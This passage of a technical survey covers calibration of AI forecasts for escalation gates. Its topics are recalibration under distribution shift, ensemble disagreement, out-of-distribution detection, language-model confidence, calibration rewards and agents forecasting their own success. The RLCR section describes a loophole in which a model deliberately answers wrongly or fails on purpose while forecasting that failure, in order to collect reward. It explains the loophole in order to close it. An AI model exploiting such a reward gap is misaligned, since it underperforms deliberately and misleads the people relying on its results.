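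Roschewitz and colleagues tried adding pictures of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the recalibration data, about one for every ten ordinary images. In single models, this improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks but often worsened it on familiar images. A likely reason is that the textures lower the model's confidence everywhere, which helps where confidence is too high and hurts elsewhere. In ensembles, whose averaging already lowers confidence, the textures often made calibration worse even under shift.

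Results on satellite images are much less favourable. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a small classifier on top of it. They added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to images from four datasets. Cloud reduced mean accuracy from 84% on clear images to 34% at the third of five cloud levels and 15% at the fifth. Confidence fell much less, and calibration errors at the fifth level ranged from 0.32 to 0.82.

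The researchers fitted temperatures on 400 clear images per dataset, as a developer who had not yet seen cloudy images would have to. At the third level of cloud, this left the average calibration error essentially unchanged for encoders trained on satellite and aerial images (0.403, up from 0.400) and raised it from 0.241 to 0.251 for encoders trained on ordinary photographs. Training on satellite and aerial images had therefore not made the encoders better calibrated under cloud, although the two groups also differ in design and size.

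Other methods helped only in some conditions. Ensembles of five classifiers reduced the error somewhat at the third level, but for one encoder, Prithvi, they increased it by 0.027 at the fifth. The five classifiers shared one fixed encoder, so they could differ less than fully separate networks. A Gaussian process, a classifier that keeps a range of possible functions instead of a single one, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

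Lehmann and colleagues also found that the order of the encoders by calibration on clear images had almost no relation to their order at the third level of cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order). An evaluator therefore couldn't have used the clear images to pick the encoder that would be best calibrated under cloud. Letting the models refuse the 10% of images on which they were least confident raised accuracy on the rest when the images were clear, but the gain shrank to nothing as the corruption grew. A gate that escalates only low-confidence cases would fail in the same way. The clouds were artificial, and the encoders were fixed, so fully retrained models might do better.

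### When more of the same data cannot help

Recalibration and averaging both rely on information in the training data. In Young's example, the training data contain no information about the hidden bit $J$. Labels in the old setting (region 0) are coin flips unrelated to $J$, while every label in the new setting (region 1) equals $J$.

A forecast for region 1 based only on data from region 0 still has the full 1 bit of entropy. Knowing $J$ would remove all the uncertainty, so in the entropy split the whole bit counts as mutual information and none of it as chance.

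This example puts the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, mutual information, in conflict with the standard definition, which is the uncertainty that more training data would remove. All of the uncertainty in the example is epistemic by the measure, but none of it is by the definition. Young therefore distinguishes chance, ignorance that more data of the same kind would remove, and ignorance that only data from somewhere else would remove.

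Young grants that the textbooks are consistent if "more data" includes data from elsewhere, but objects that many working systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data, and that researchers often validate an estimate by showing that it shrinks as the dataset grows. In a second, continuous example, the uncertainty about the distant point rose by about a quarter as the number of familiar observations went from 2 to 32.

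The example also works with noisy labels. Suppose labels in region 1 match $J$ only 90% of the time. Chance then accounts for 0.47 bit of the uncertainty about a label there, and ignorance of $J$ accounts for 0.53 bit. One label from region 1 reduces the 0.53 bit to about 0.21, and more labels reduce it further. A million labels from region 0 would leave it at 0.53.

An ideal ensemble for this noisy case would have half its members forecast 10% and the other half 90%, one group for each value of $J$. Its disagreement would equal the missing 0.53 bit. But if developers train each network on many problems of this kind, each with its own hidden bit, the networks see labels from region 1 during training that give no information about the bit in the next problem. The forecast with the best expected score is then 50%, and every well-trained network converges on it. The ensemble's disagreement falls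 to zero, even though the hidden bit is still unknown.

Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this task. The networks' disagreement fell from 0.33 bit early in training to 0.0005 bit at the end, while the correct value stayed at 0.53 bit. Recalibration can't fix this, because a forecast of 50% is already calibrated across many such problems.

Networks that developers train once, on a single dataset, can have the opposite problem. Young analyses ensembles of linear models with more adjustable weights than training examples. All members fit the data perfectly, and away from the data their forecasts differ only because they started from different random weights. Doubling the size of these starting weights quadruples the variance between the forecasts, even though the evidence is the same. Ensembles of 256 such models matched the formula for this variance with a median error of 1.9%.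 Real networks are not linear and usually fall between these two cases, but the proofs show that a gate can't take low disagreement to mean that nothing is missing.

Ensembles also have good theoretical support. Jain and Bates start from the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that refits a model to many randomly reweighted versions of its data and measures how much the results vary. They prove that, as the dataset grows, the disagreement among these models approaches the mutual information that an ideal Bayesian calculation would give. They also split this disagreement into a part due to reweighting the data and a part due to randomness in training.

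They measured both parts on four datasets: two of photographs, one of skin images and one of news articles. The part due to the data was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the part due to training. An ordinary deep ensemble, which varies only the training, recovered 83% to 94% of the part due to training and ranked the cases in nearly the same order (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96). Ensembles therefore captured most of an estimate that has a sound theoretical basis.

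The proof assumes that the model can represent the truth and that enough data would determine its parameters. Jain and Bates concede that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. The second fails in Young's example, where no amount of data from region 0 determines $J$. Mutual information doesn't shrink at all in that example, whereas under Jain and Bates's assumptions it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of examples $n$ grows. So the two results are compatible. Disagreement is a reasonable estimate of ignorance where the training data bear on the question, but can be worthless elsewhere. The same caution applies when developers use disagreement as a warning in robot world models, which predict the next state of an environment from an action.

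### Recognising an unfamiliar input

If the forecasts can't be trusted in unfamiliar situations, a gate might instead detect those situations and escalate them. Researchers have built many detectors for out-of-distribution inputs, usually from a classifier trained only on familiar data. Some detectors measure how far the classifier's features, the numbers in the layer just before the output, lie from the features of the training data. Others treat a low top probability in the classifier's output as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

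*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither distance in feature space nor a low top probability tests whether an input comes from a different source. The distance shows whether the input looks unusual to this classifier, and the top probability shows whether the classifier is unsure which of its known labels to choose. An input from a new source can look ordinary to the classifier and receive a confident label.

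A network trained on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks learned to tell them apart with about 95% accuracy. The network was then shown dogs, and a detector based on feature distance had an AUROC of 0.537 for recognising them as unfamiliar, hardly better than chance. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. A network can separate cats from airplanes and trucks by relying on fur and legs, which dogs also have, and nothing in its training rewarded it for learning how cats and dogs differ.

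An agent's classifier could fail in the same way. If it learned to separate deletions from read-only commands, it might not distinguish a permanent deletion on a new platform from a reversible one, because that difference never mattered in training.

Detectors based on the output also do not reliably distinguish unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. Detectors separated these familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones poorly, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers also gave confident labels to many unfamiliar images. Across 14 image models, detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

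Detectors did even worse with a text classifier that was 96.3% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another. They failed to flag as unfamiliar more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets. One of these, SNLI, involves the same task, so the classifier may still have answered many of its examples correctly. A gate needs to stop only the inputs for which the forecast of harm is wrong, not every input from a new source, and standard detection tests don't measure how well a detector catches those inputs.

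Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies:

- **Larger models.** These detect more, but slowly. The researchers trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector would not have. Even with the features of a very large model trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC on a hard test stayed more than 0.05 short of perfect.
- **Training on outside images.** Developers can train a network to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images. This improved detection on most tests of new classes, but accuracy on distorted versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%. The textures of Roschewitz and colleagues were less risky, because temperature scaling leaves the predicted labels unchanged.
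- **An "other" class.** A network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other", but not hamsters and mice.
- **Epistemic uncertainty.** As a Bayesian classifier saw more familiar data, it became surer of its parameters and worse at detecting new classes.

Modelling the familiar data directly doesn't solve the problem either, because a generative model of that data estimates only how probable an input is among familiar ones, while detection depends on how much more probable it is under some other source. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar data follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar data follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags points far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A detector that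 flags only high values reaches 0.92, but choosing it requires knowing on which side the unfamiliar data lie.

### When detection is possible

Learning theory can specify what information a detector would need in advance. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study a learner that is trained only on familiar examples and must later separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. They ask whether the learner can make its error as small as desired, and whether the number of examples this takes can be known beforehand.

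| What is known in advance | Can a detector learn? | Can the number of examples be fixed beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide | Not in general | No |
| They are always at least a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They never coincide, and one of the two has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
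| They never coincide, and the familiar inputs have a density over a region without holes or dents | Yes | No |

Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, a learner cannot always tell them apart, because any finite set of familiar examples leaves gaps, and unfamiliar inputs may lie in those gaps, arbitrarily close to the examples. If the minimum distance $\tau$ between the two kinds of input is known, the learner can accept every input within $\tau$ of a familiar example and flag everything else. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as more examples fill the familiar region.

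The number of examples needed can still be enormous. If the familiar region is ten times as wide as $\tau$ in each of $d$ independent directions, covering it takes on the order of $10^d$ examples, or about 100 for two directions and ten billion for ten. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on many benchmarks because their data happen to be well separated.

A detector can't separate two situations that differ only in a hidden rule. Suppose a deletion command and everything else the agent can see are the same on two platforms, but only one platform keeps a recoverable copy. The detector then receives identical inputs, so better features wouldn't help. The agent needs another observation, which it could get by reading the platform's documentation or by first deleting a worthless test volume.

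Detectors remain useful for novelty that developers can anticipate. Li and colleagues accept that an "other" class works if its examples resemble what the system will later meet, and that broad earlier training generally improves detection. Lehmann and colleagues see some promise in the network's internal signals, because the encoders' representations changed under cloud even where confidence stayed too high. It is not yet known whether such signals lead to better forecasts.

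An alarm from a detector can be a good reason to escalate an action, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the situation is familiar. Developers of software agents also have a simpler option than image researchers do. They can list the platforms and commands on which they have tested the agent and treat everything else as unfamiliar. This would catch a new platform even if its commands looked exactly like the old ones, but it would miss a rule change on a listed platform.

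## Obtaining probabilities from a language model and training them

Most software agents run on a language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose a developer wants the model to estimate the chance that deleting a volume will affect live data. The developer can read the probabilities the model computes for possible next tokens, ask the model for a number, or ask the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. These methods can give widely different results for the same model and question. Most research on them uses quiz and exam questions, so it tests whether a model can tell that its answer is correct. Whether an answer is correct is easier to check than whether an action will cause damage.

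### Token probabilities, stated numbers and repeated answers

Before it writes each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the answer is a plain "yes" or "no", the probability of "yes" is available without extra computation. The probability of a longer answer is harder to obtain because it is split among different wordings, such as "only the test data" and "nothing but test data". *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also points out that companies that sell access to their models often withhold these probabilities.

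Models that reason in writing before they answer usually settle on an answer while reasoning, so they then give the tokens of the final answer probabilities close to 1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, using questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The average token probability ranked correct answers above wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.72), but it was far too high, with an expected calibration error of 0.36.

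Asking a model to state a probability takes only a few extra tokens and works with any model. But the stated number is text the model has learned to write, and it can change with the wording of the request. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, asked three small open models how confident they were in their answers to mathematics problems. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and their stated confidence was mostly high even when their answers were wrong.

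Repeated answers need neither access to the token probabilities nor a stated number. The developer runs the question several times with some randomness, groups the answers that mean the same, and uses the share of each group as its probability. Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023 to summarise the spread as semantic entropy:

$$H = -\sum_g P(g)\log_2 P(g)$$

Here $P(g)$ is the probability of the group of answers with meaning $g$. Suppose seven of ten answers mean "only test data", two mean "an outage" and one means "permanent loss". The semantic entropy is then 1.16 bits. If all ten answers were worded differently and the developer treated each wording as a separate answer, the entropy would be 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers.

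This method takes ten times the computation and requires a way to decide which answers mean the same thing. It also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, just as an ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, a 2026 paper on confidence calibration, reports that agreement among repeated answers to factual questions had an AUROC of 0.739 but a calibration error of 0.322. Agreement may therefore be more useful for deciding which answers to check first than for setting a percentage threshold.

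### What later training does to the numbers

Two 2022 papers, one by Kadavath and colleagues and one by Lin and colleagues, showed that language models could give fairly well-calibrated confidence when prompted in the right way. Kadavath's group asked a model whether a proposed answer was true and read the probability of the token "true". A base model has only learned to predict text, and developers usually train it further on human ratings or on tasks with checkable answers. Damani and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as evidence that this further training often erodes calibration. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that, for models trained on human ratings, the confidence a model gave as a number was better calibrated than its token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues found that these numbers were still too high.

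In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked calibration error while they fine-tuned the language model Llama3-8B on science questions and trained two image classifiers. In all three models, the error reached its lowest point early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly.

In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in an agent's decisions. A small model had to choose between answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user, and saying that it could not help. Training on correct choices raised its accuracy from 69% to 72%, but the share of its wrong decisions that had low uncertainty, measured from token probabilities, rose from 34.5% to 70.2%. After this training, a system that escalated only uncertain decisions would have missed about twice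 the share of mistakes.

The best commercial models of early 2026 did much better on short questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private four-option multiple-choice questions and asked for a confidence with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% every time, so its confidence helped distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the 0.1875 expected from picking answers at random and stating 25%.

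Fifty of the questions were impossible to answer without having been there, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a given day. The best models gave low confidence on these, and were right somewhat more often than their stated confidence implied. This is encouraging, although such questions are obviously unanswerable. When a familiar deletion command is used on a platform with an unfamiliar backup rule, there is no such obvious sign that the outcome is uncertain.

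*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered 2026 study, tested 11 models and found them overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. The study did not cover the leading models of November 2026, which were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a report by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

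### Why a right-or-wrong reward teaches guessing

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts that earn a higher reward more likely. The usual reward for reasoning tasks is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's best guess has probability $p$ of being correct, guessing earns $p$ on average and declining earns 0, so guessing is better even when $p$ is 1%. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so nothing in the training corrects a model that claims 100% confidence when $p$ is lower.

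If a wrong answer lost one point instead, guessing would earn $p-(1-p) = 2p-1$ on average, which is better than declining only if $p$ is above 50%. Artificial Analysis (2025) applied this idea in AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions whose main score counts a wrong answer as worse than declining. The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gives a wrong answer rather than declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort.

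This guessing rate can show whether a model tends to stop when it doesn't have an answer, which matters for an agent that should ask its user. But it doesn't measure calibration, because it doesn't include stated probabilities. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, gives 204 wrong answers and declines the other 196. Its guessing rate is 204 out of 400, or 51%, regardless of how confident it says it is. About 75% of the answers it gives are correct, so it is calibrated if it states 75% confidence in each and badly overconfident if it states 99%.

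A model can also get a low guessing rate by declining nearly every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on the leaderboard that Artificial Analysis published in September 2026. Conversely, a perfectly calibrated model that faced no penalty for wrong answers would do best to guess every time, which would give it a rate of 100%.

### Rewarding an accurate probability

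The Brier score offers a way to reward the stated number itself. Let $Y$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let $c$ be the model's stated confidence. The Brier reward is $1-(c-Y)^2$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the average penalty is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, as for any Brier score, so the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[1-(c-Y)^2] = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2.$$

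Only the last term depends on $c$, and it is zero when $c = p$. For an answer with a 30% chance of being correct, the average score is 0.79 for stating 30%, 0.70 for stating 0% and 0.43 for stating 90%.

Used alone, this reward has a loophole. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% earns the full reward of 1. An agent could similarly fail on purpose and forecast its failure perfectly. Damani and colleagues close the loophole in RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) by keeping the point for a correct answer:

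$$R = Y - (c-Y)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The best confidence to report is still $p$, and reporting it now gives an expected reward of $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score, which is also a proper scoring rule, would reward some deliberately wrong answers more. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, reported with 50% confidence, would receive $0.5 + \ln 0.5 \approx -0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer reported with 0% confidence would receive 0.

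The researchers tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Answering each training question required two particular paragraphs. The researchers removed neither, one or both, so the model often lacked some of the evidence. With the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, the model answered 63.0% of such questions correctly, with a calibration error and Brier score of 0.37 each and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy would get these scores if it always stated 100% confidence. With RLCR, accuracy was nearly the same at 62.1%, while calibration error fell to 0.03 and AUROC rose to 0.69.

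RLCR also requires the model to analyse its uncertainty in writing before it states a number. The analysis helps, but the reward matters more. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose only to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained with the ordinary reward reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Does trained calibration carry over to new tasks?

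Damani and colleagues also tested the model on six sets of questions from outside its training, covering mathematics, science, common sense and obscure facts. Its calibration error was 0.21, seven times as high as on the training task but still much lower than the 0.46 of the model trained with the ordinary reward. Two separate networks trained only to judge the answers had errors of 0.07 and 0.09 on the original task, but 0.24 and 0.33 on the new ones. Calibration on familiar questions therefore poorly predicted calibration on unfamiliar ones. On some new tasks, the RLCR model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers to the same question also added up to more than 100%.

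Wang and colleagues ran a broader test with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. They trained it on mathematics with RLCR and four other methods that reward calibration, then tested it on eight sets of general questions. All five methods had higher calibration errors on the general questions (0.24 to 0.48) than on mathematics (0.12 to 0.28).

They trace part of the problem to the narrow range of numbers that the model states before training. Reinforcement learning can only reward or penalise a number that the model actually writes. If the model states the number $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the training signal on the score $\eta_i$ behind that choice is

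$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i(u_i - J),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and $J$ is the average reward over all the numbers it might state. A model that almost never writes "30%" therefore learns very slowly that 30% would have been right. After RLCR, accuracy on a hard set of mathematics problems was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

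Before reinforcement learning begins, their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole scale from 0 to 1. The researchers sample 50 answers to each training question and assign each answer a target halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). They then fine-tune the model on these targets, with every value equally common.

| Training method and task | ECE on trained task | ECE on other tasks | Brier score on other tasks |
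|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward, several paragraphs (Damani and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| RLCR, several paragraphs (Damani and colleagues) | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| RLCR, mathematics (Damani and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| RLCR, mathematics (Wang and colleagues) | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR, mathematics (Wang and colleagues) | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

The models answered between 44% and 56% of the other tasks correctly. Giving a model's average accuracy on those tasks as the probability for every question would produce a Brier score of about 0.25. Two of the four calibration-trained models in the table do worse than that, and the other two do only slightly better. This is a somewhat unfair standard, since nobody knows a model's accuracy on a truly new task in advance. Still, the comparison shows that reward training removed much false certainty but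 added little information about which new answers were correct.

Other transfer experiments suggest that transfer depends heavily on how similar the tasks are. *CALIBER*, a 2026 paper on training a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning, reports that training on mathematics improved calibration on graduate-level science questions and general trivia. It treats SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, as a more extreme shift and interprets those results separately. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) trains a separate calibrator on the outputs of several language models and tests it on unseen classification tasks. It assesses coverage by checking whether the new tasks fall within the region that the training tasks occupy.

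*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a predictor trained to estimate confidence from a model's internal signals on one kind of task did not work reliably on another. The tasks covered factual recall, logic and mathematics. For a gate, the safest assumption is that trained calibration extends to new questions of a familiar kind, and that a new kind of task needs its own test.

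### Training an agent to forecast its own success

An agent needs to forecast the outcome of a whole run, which may depend on dozens of later actions. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, to do this in the simulated household ALFWorld. At each step, the agent chose an action and stated the probability that the run would succeed. It attempted each training task six times. The result of each attempt, 1 for success or 0 for failure, served as the label for every step in it. The agent earned a Brier reward for its forecasts as well as a reward for success.

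Hathidara tested four versions of this reward on 128 new tasks. Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, while the agent still completed about a fifth of its episodes. A control agent rewarded for success and correct output format, but not for calibration, stayed at 0.429.

Much of this improvement consists of learning that success is rare. Failed episodes run longer, so only about 5% of steps belonged to successful ones. The average predicted probability of success was 48% for the untrained agent and 8% to 16% for the trained agents. The trained agents' Brier scores ranged from 0.044 to 0.054. Always predicting the share of an agent's steps that belong to successful episodes (4.6% to 5.7%, depending on the agent) would give scores in the same range.

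A bonus in the reward probably explains some of the remaining error. Two versions of the reward added $0.1 \times 4c(1-c)$ to keep the stated numbers away from 0% and 100%. Repeating the derivation with this bonus gives a best answer of $(p+0.2)/1.4$ instead of $p$, so an agent certain to fail should state 14%. The agents trained with these two versions stated 16% on average and had calibration errors of about 0.115. The other two versions instead rewarded differences between forecasts for the same task, and their agents stated about 8%, with errors of about 0.054.

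#### Separating difficulty, stage and foresight

A forecast can rank steps well for three reasons. The task may be easy, the episode may be at a telling stage, or the agent may recognise that this attempt is going well. Only the last would help a gate decide whether to stop one attempt at a task and let another continue. Hathidara's protocol separates these reasons by restricting which steps it compares when it calculates AUROC:

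| Comparison | What can raise AUROC | Untrained agent | Four trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two steps, first three steps | Difficulty, stage, foresight | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Average confidence per task, first three steps | Difficulty | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Attempts at the same task, first three steps | Stage, foresight | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Same task and same step number, all steps | Foresight | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |

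The protocol also scores a forecaster that uses only the step number and always ranks earlier steps higher. Over all steps, its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.85, higher than that of every trained agent (0.74 to 0.80). Over the first three steps, its AUROC fell to 0.50, so the step number can't explain the improvement there.

The agents improved mainly at recognising which tasks they would fail. At the first step, before any feedback from the simulator, AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. The agents did not clearly improve at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, the measure Hathidara had chosen in advance. However, few tasks had both kinds of attempt, and the paired comparisons used only 7 to 13 tasks, so they could have missed a moderate improvement.

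The forecasts were still useful for choosing when to continue. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful episodes, compared with 49% before training and 20% of early steps overall. But within that top group, higher confidence didn't reliably mean a higher chance of success. Hathidara therefore recommends that a controller use a band of high confidence instead of only the highest values.

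#### How much the step number and output length explain

A second experiment trained the agent on recorded episodes from ALFWorld, the text adventure TextWorld and the simulated online shop WebShop. The forecasts ranked steps much better after training. Yet a simple formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output did better still in two of the three environments:

| Environment | Untrained confidence (AUROC) | Trained confidence | Step number and output length | Trained confidence, adjusted for both |
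|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

The last column gives the AUROC that remains after subtracting what step number and output length predict. It is above chance in every case. The same adjustment leaves almost no predictive signal for the untrained agent, so training added some information. The WebShop result is the most impressive of the three, but it rests on only 18 to 23 successful steps.

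Before training, the average uncertainty of the agent's tokens predicted success much better than its stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.741 in ALFWorld, 0.667 in TextWorld and 0.806 in WebShop. After training, the AUROC fell below chance in two of these environments, to 0.399 in TextWorld and 0.430 in WebShop, which means that the agent's tokens tended to be more certain on steps that led to failure than on steps that led to success. A developer who trains one kind of confidence therefore has to check the others again.

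The exact form of the reward made little difference to the ranking. In WebShop, six forms, including one that isn't a proper scoring rule and one that rewards only the order of the forecasts, gave AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882. Training on the task reward alone gave 0.559. The form may still matter for calibration, which AUROC doesn't measure.

#### New environments and rare harms

Hathidara also trained the agent live in TextWorld. Over the first three steps, the agent became better at distinguishing attempts at the same task, by 0.07 in AUROC on the tasks that allowed a paired comparison. A control experiment did not show whether the calibration reward caused this, because training also made the agent state its confidence more consistently. In live WebShop runs, fewer than 2% of episodes succeeded, too few to judge. A 14-billion-parameter agent improved slightly in ALFWorld, from 0.697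 to 0.729, which may be due to chance.

The TextWorld agent learned from TextWorld episodes, so the experiment shows that the method works in a second environment after retraining. It doesn't test whether an agent trained in ALFWorld makes good forecasts in TextWorld, which is closer to what happens when a software agent has to use a new hosting platform.

Applying the method to harm would also take far more data. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of causing damage, about 89% of groups of six attempts will contain no damage. The agent can learn from those groups that damage is rare, but not what distinguishes a harmful attempt from a harmless one at the same task. Developers would need many more attempts, or simulated tasks designed to make damage common. If they used simulated tasks, they would have to correct the forecasts for the lower rate of damage in real work.

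## Forecasting outcomes nobody knew at training time

Most tests of stated confidence use questions whose answers someone already knew, so a model may have met the answer in its training text. That can't happen if the outcome didn't exist when the model was trained, and it is unlikely if researchers remove every similar case from the training data. Researchers have run such tests on world events, laboratory experiments, tropical cyclones and genetic changes in cells. The best AI systems now forecast world events about as well as very good human forecasters, but AI systems did much worse in the other three areas.

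### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench is a public benchmark that asks AI systems for probabilities of future events. It collects new questions every night and regularly samples new rounds, according to the research group Epoch AI. Half of the 500 questions in a round are "dataset" questions, which templates generate from databases of prices, economic statistics or armed conflicts (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*). The other half are "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price works as a probability.

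The leaderboard converts the Brier score $B$ into a percentage, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, call the Brier Index:

$$\text{Brier Index} = 100 \times (1 - \sqrt{B})$$

On the index, perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. When the index was introduced, superforecasters, people who have repeatedly been among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments, scored 70.6 and the best AI systems scored 67.9. These correspond to Brier scores of about 0.086 and 0.103.

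The superforecasters and the newer AI systems answered different questions, so the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a negative result means the forecaster did better than the market. On the 57 market questions from the superforecasters' round that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, which gives an adjusted score of −0.017.

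### The finding of likely parity

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that the accuracy of several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Its earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had extrapolated parity to November 2026, with a wide margin of error.

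Cassi AI's system ranked first, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute calculated the probability that a difference as large as the observed one would arise by chance if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the xAI and DeepMind entries. The data are therefore consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest gap in either direction.

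The comparison also rests on the Brier score, so even equal scores would not show equal calibration.

### How a leading system makes a forecast

Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and filters what it finds. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and gives the final probability.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system in more detail. Several agents research the question independently, each choosing its next search based on what it has already found. A supervisor agent looks for where they disagree, runs further searches to settle those disagreements, and produces a combined forecast. A formula then corrects that forecast for typical errors.

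Search moderately improved forecasts on past ForecastBench questions, where the Brier score was 0.123 without search and 0.114 when the agents could choose their own searches. The difference was much larger on live questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times as high. It gives the system's live score with search as 0.100, on only 64 questions, which implies about 0.36 without search.

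Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The system without search did worse, so it must have given confident forecasts that were wrong. Its knowledge was out of date, and its stated probabilities were not close enough to 50% to reflect this.

Averaging several runs helps because a single run can miss an important article or start from the wrong base rate. When Alur and colleagues asked a language model only to read and combine the forecasts, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than the plain average. Letting it search for facts that would settle the disagreements worked better. But *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tested a version of this search method on ForecastBench questions and found it worse than the average.

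#### Recalibration and small probabilities

Alur and colleagues found that language models often hedge on world events, for instance by giving 60% to something with a true probability of 85%. This is the opposite of the overconfidence that other researchers found on hard quiz questions. The usual correction, called Platt scaling, adjusts the forecast $p$ to a new value $p'$ using two numbers, $a$ and $b$, fitted to past results:

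$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

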